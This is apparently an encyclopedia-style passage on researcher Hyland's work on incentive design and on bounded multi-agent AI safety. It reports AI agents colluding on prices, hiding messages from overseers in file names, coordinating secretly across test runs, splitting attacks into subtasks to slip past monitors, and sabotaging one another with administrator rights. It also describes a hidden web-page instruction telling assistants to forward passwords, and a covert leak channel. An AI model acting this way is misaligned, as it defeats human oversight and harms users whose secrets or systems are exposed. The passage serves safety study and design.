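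Some options can never win in this way, even if no other option is at least as good on every feature. Suppose one option has values of 1 and 2 on two features, a second has 2 and 1, and a third has 1.1 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two scores at least 1.5, while the third always scores 1.1. A principal can check in polynomial time whether suitable weights exist, so the running time grows manageably with the number of options and features. The corresponding design problems in Part I need exponential time or worse with known methods. This one is easier partly because it involves a single agent whose values the principal already knows.

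Hyland also simulated a principal that first asks the agent to compare pairs of options, to learn which features the agent tends to weigh most. The principal then mentions features until the agent's weights are close to a target. Hyland has not tested the method on people, whose choices often violate the axioms behind the model. He hopes AI systems could use such methods to help people act on their deeper values, but warns that the same methods could manipulate people without their noticing. The model does not distinguish between these uses, since the principal's target can be any set of weights.

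## Postdoctoral work and the case for limited AI agents, 2026

After his doctorate, Hyland stayed in Oxford's computer science department. He describes himself on his staff page as a postdoctoral research associate on the Large Agent Collider project. In 2026 he and nine co-authors published a proposal to build AI systems out of many deliberately limited agents.

### The Large Agent Collider

The project is about agent-based models, the type of simulation Hyland had built for immune cells as a student. In March 2020 an agent-based model of COVID-19 helped persuade the UK government to order a lockdown, and critics then raised many objections to the model. In *The Large Agent Collider*, the University of Oxford says the project aims to make large agent-based models valid and robust, and names four obstacles. Modellers put important assumptions in program code, where others can't easily find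 them. They lack good ways to give simulated agents realistic behaviour, and to calibrate and validate a model. Model checking, the method on which Hyland's doctoral field is based, is not yet suited to these models.

Michael Wooldridge leads the project with Anisoara Calinescu. His fellowship funds it with over £3.5 million for five years, the University of Oxford announced in *Professor Michael Wooldridge has been awarded the Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship*. In the announcement, he crudely describes the calibration problem as how anyone can be confident that a dollar in a simulation corresponds to a dollar in the real world. Part of the answer is simulation-based inference, which estimates a model's settings by comparing its output with real data. This method is among the research topics of Joel Dyer, a senior researcher on the project and another co-author of the 2026 proposal,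 according to the Large Agent Collider in *Joel Dyer*.

The project's official end date was 30 September 2026. Hyland's staff page still listed his post at the start of that month. No extension or successor project is known to have been announced, and it is not publicly known whether his post has continued.

### Programming incentives

In the introduction and conclusion of his thesis, Hyland sets out his broader views on AI. He expects an "agentic web", in which programs act for their users online and deal with people and one another. His central message is that people can, where feasible and reasonable, treat incentives as a "programmable and verifiable substrate" for these dealings. A contract or a tax would then be like software that a computer can write and check.

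Hyland's method for goals with degrees of success is the closest of his own results to the imagined "incentive compiler". Temporal logic, in which the designer states a goal, serves as the compiler's front end, and model-checking algorithms serve as its back end. Since the running times in Part I rule out this method for most large systems, Hyland suggests relaxing some assumptions and using machine learning to find incentive schemes. A learned scheme could adapt as the agents change, but it would normally lack the proof that made the compiler attractive.

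He also warns that misaligned incentives among AI agents can harm third parties, and that the people who design incentives are boundedly rational too. For example, governments have paid bounties for dead pests, and citizens responded by breeding them. With many agents, a designer has to predict how they will respond to one another as well as to the incentive. Incentives may also lose their effect as agents get used to them, or create habits that continue after the incentives end.

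Hyland's main ethical concern is autonomy. He cites work suggesting that an agent's openness to influence can conflict with its power to influence its surroundings, so an incentive that works well may leave people with less control. He thinks the line between manipulation and helpful decision support is blurry. One limitation he notes is that any model is far smaller than the world it describes. Another is that his models leave out the social norms and institutions that fill gaps in real contracts.

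### What makes an agent bounded

The thesis is mostly about steering agents whose abilities are taken as given. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (2026), Hyland and colleagues propose choosing those abilities and keeping them narrow. Hyland, Daniel Jarne Ornia and Nicholas Bishop are equal first authors. The others include Wooldridge, Tomáš Gavenčiak of ACS and Pedro Ortega, whose theory of bounded rationality underlies Part II of the thesis. Oxford's research archive received the paper on 26 May 2026 and lists it as an unpublished preprint. A shorter web version is dated June 2026. It is a position paper that offers arguments and a research agenda but reports no experiments of its own.

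AI companies have mostly made progress by giving single models more data, computing power and tools. Hyland and colleagues call the result a monolith and worry that its useful and harmful abilities grow together. They propose instead a bounded multi-agent system (BMAS), made up of agents whose abilities, permissions and resources are deliberately limited.

They define an agent as bounded with respect to a set of goals if some limit on its information, design, resources or available actions stops it from achieving all of them perfectly and without cost. The same agent can be bounded for one set of goals and not for another. For example, a pocket calculator is practically perfect at the sums it supports but cannot prove a theorem.

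Agents with the same goal can also have different limits, as two chess programs show. One looks up its moves in a table of positions from past games, which records the move that worked best in each. The other has a fixed model of chess and plays out possible continuations before it moves. Extra memory for past positions helps only the first program, and extra thinking time helps only the second. A designer who wants to limit an agent therefore has to know which resource its ability depends on.

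Limits can be hard, such as a missing permission or a fixed amount of computation, or soft, such as a penalty for having a large effect on the world. Hyland and colleagues cite the PDO as one source of soft limits, since it penalises departures from habit. They do not know whether an agent limited in one resource, such as how far ahead it plans, will compensate with another.

### One task in a bounded system

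Hyland and colleagues' clearest case for dividing up a system is an assistant that reads a user's private mail, browses the web and sends messages. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta", because text on a malicious web page can cause the assistant to send out the user's secrets.

Suppose the user wants to arrange a visit to a supplier. The assistant has to find a free time in the user's mail, look up the supplier's opening hours and send a request. The supplier's website contains hidden instructions for AI assistants to forward any passwords they can find. A single agent that can do all three tasks might follow them.

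In a BMAS, a web agent reads the page in a sandbox without access to the mail. It can return only opening hours, in a fixed format. A mail agent returns only a list of free times. A planner picks a time, and a verifier checks the request against the user's instructions. A sending agent, which can't read the mail or the web, sends what the verifier approves. The hidden text may still fool the web agent, but the worst that agent can do by itself is report the wrong hours. The system logs each exchange, so people can later find out which component failed.

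The core safety argument is that if a harm requires several abilities at once, designers can put those abilities in different agents and guard the connections between them. Hyland and colleagues add that narrow agents are easier to test, because a verifier only has to check that permitted inputs lead to permitted outputs. They also expect agents with limited abilities to be less likely to scheme.

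Their capability argument starts from cells, firms and scientific communities, which accomplish things that no member could alone. For AI, they propose that a general model should work out how to do a new task, and a narrow agent should then take over the routine work. The narrow agent's success rate and cost are easier to measure, and training it further does not disturb other agents' skills. The analogies make it plausible that limited agents can be capable together, but they don't establish that a BMAS would match a leading AI model on a given task.

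K. Eric Drexler made a similar case in 2019 for "comprehensive AI services", a collection of limited services in place of one general intelligence. Hyland and his co-authors acknowledge his influence. Their components, unlike Drexler's services, are agents that plan and respond to incentives, which makes contracts, voting, reputation and the other tools of institutional design relevant.

### Abilities that recombine

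Splitting up an ability does not guarantee that it stays split. The system can reassemble it through delegation, and Hyland and colleagues concede that safety depends on the whole network of interactions. They write this as

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G,

where each P is a guarantee about one component and G is the guarantee wanted for the system. Even if every component keeps its own guarantee, G may fail.

The supplier example can fail in this way. If the mail agent can offer any of eight free times, its choice can carry three bits of information. A corrupted mail agent could therefore leak a 30-bit secret in ten messages without breaking its format. The authors reply that designers should separate knowledge from authority and proposals from approval, and should monitor patterns of communication as well as content. They also call for theorems on when local guarantees combine into a global one, and say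 that without them modularity is only a rule of thumb.

Attackers have already exploited this weakness. Anderson reviewed three cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026). In one, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group had Claude break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the divided work. Anderson also cites research in which monitors that follow one agent at a time miss such attacks. A BMAS would therefore need a monitor that tracks activity across components, and that monitor would hold much of the information the design was meant to keep separate.

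Agents can also create communication channels that nobody designed. During a cyberattack on the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used file names in a compromised package manager, a tool for distributing software, as a hidden message board. They shared attack methods there, and one cited its peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents set it up again. In the third case, the UK AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating across test runs through public code repositories.

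Anderson concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups, but he is cautious about what the OpenAI case shows. The company had switched off its monitoring for the tests and used models with weakened refusals. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The incident is good evidence that agents will use a leaky channel, but it shows little about what they would do under the monitoring that a BMAS requires.

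### Collusion and shared mistakes

Hyland and his co-authors want agents to communicate only through channels that people can read, with monitors watching for collusion. An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that these measures would not be enough. Three to eight agents sold goods bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings, so a monitor would have seen the prices but no message proposing a deal.

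Similar agents also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them less useful for checking one another. Hyland and colleagues discuss Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows how voting can make a group more reliable than its members. If each agent is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. If they all err on the same questions, the majority is right 60% of the time, no matter how many agents vote.

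Copies of one model can be far from independent. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents started a programming project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branches the same name. In another, agents sharing a system with limited capacity flooded it with automatic requests, and one run ended with 2.4 million job requests and 117 accepted jobs. Hyland and colleagues recommend varying the models, data and tools. Anderson likewise wants monitors to come from a different model family than the agents they watch. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

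### A new monolith

Someone or something has to divide the work. A central orchestrator that can see everything and command every agent would recreate the monolith at a higher level, so Hyland and colleagues argue that the orchestrator needs limits too, such as a narrow mandate to assign tasks and fixed rules for doing so. Several orchestrators could check one another, and people could make safety-critical decisions. This shifts part of the problem to coordination among the orchestrators, and the authors accept that some systems will need several nested layers.

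Agents that take orders also pose a risk. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training models to work under an orchestrator was an important reason its agents deferred to other agents during the Hugging Face attack. A BMAS needs components that accept delegated work, so it would have to keep them from accepting work from the wrong source. Hyland and colleagues call for messages traceable to a sender and ways to establish an agent's identity, but leave open how reputation should work when anyone can copy an agent or run it under a new name.

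### The price of coordination

Dividing information among agents protects privacy, but it can make the group worse at deciding. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice such as whom to hire. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were spread among individual agents. Across 400 trials per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A BMAS that gives each agent only the data it needs could have the same problem when nobody knows beforehand which facts need to be considered together.

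The drawbacks are smaller on work that divides more easily. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws, with a shared forum where they could coordinate and review one another's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinated group therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents about 310,000. However, about half of the group's finds were outside the main directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, Anthropic judges that the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the methods complemented each other.

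Building something together was harder. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of code changes, but few made it into the shared program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of its changes. Making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

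Hyland and colleagues do not claim that a BMAS is always better. They would use a single model when a task depends on one shared context or a long chain of steps, and several agents when the work divides well or when privacy and verification matter enough to outweigh the drawbacks. This reply is sensible, but it narrows the proposal, because they say open-ended research and complex strategic planning may be hard to divide. These are among the tasks people most want very capable AI to do.

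### Permissions

The strongest support for limiting agents comes from an experiment that gave them too much power. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Over four hours, the agents came to treat one another as saboteurs. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes and disguised harmful code as a competitor's work. Across 120 runs per model, Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time, sometimes after locking the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

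The agents could do this because they had administrator rights on the shared machine. In a BMAS, an agent that translates code would have no permission to disable accounts, so much of this sabotage would be impossible whatever the agent's goals. The conflict would remain, since the three instructions were incompatible. *SoK* (2026), a review of 197 works on the security of language-model agents, also stresses permissions. It finds that security depends on how hostile influence passes between parties and on what data and authority that influence can reach.

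None of these experiments compared a BMAS with a monolith. Anthropic's agents were general-purpose models, and any limits on what they knew or could do were there for the experiment, not for safety. Hyland and colleagues list this comparison among their open problems and want both kinds of system tested on the same tasks, with the same resources and risk tolerance.
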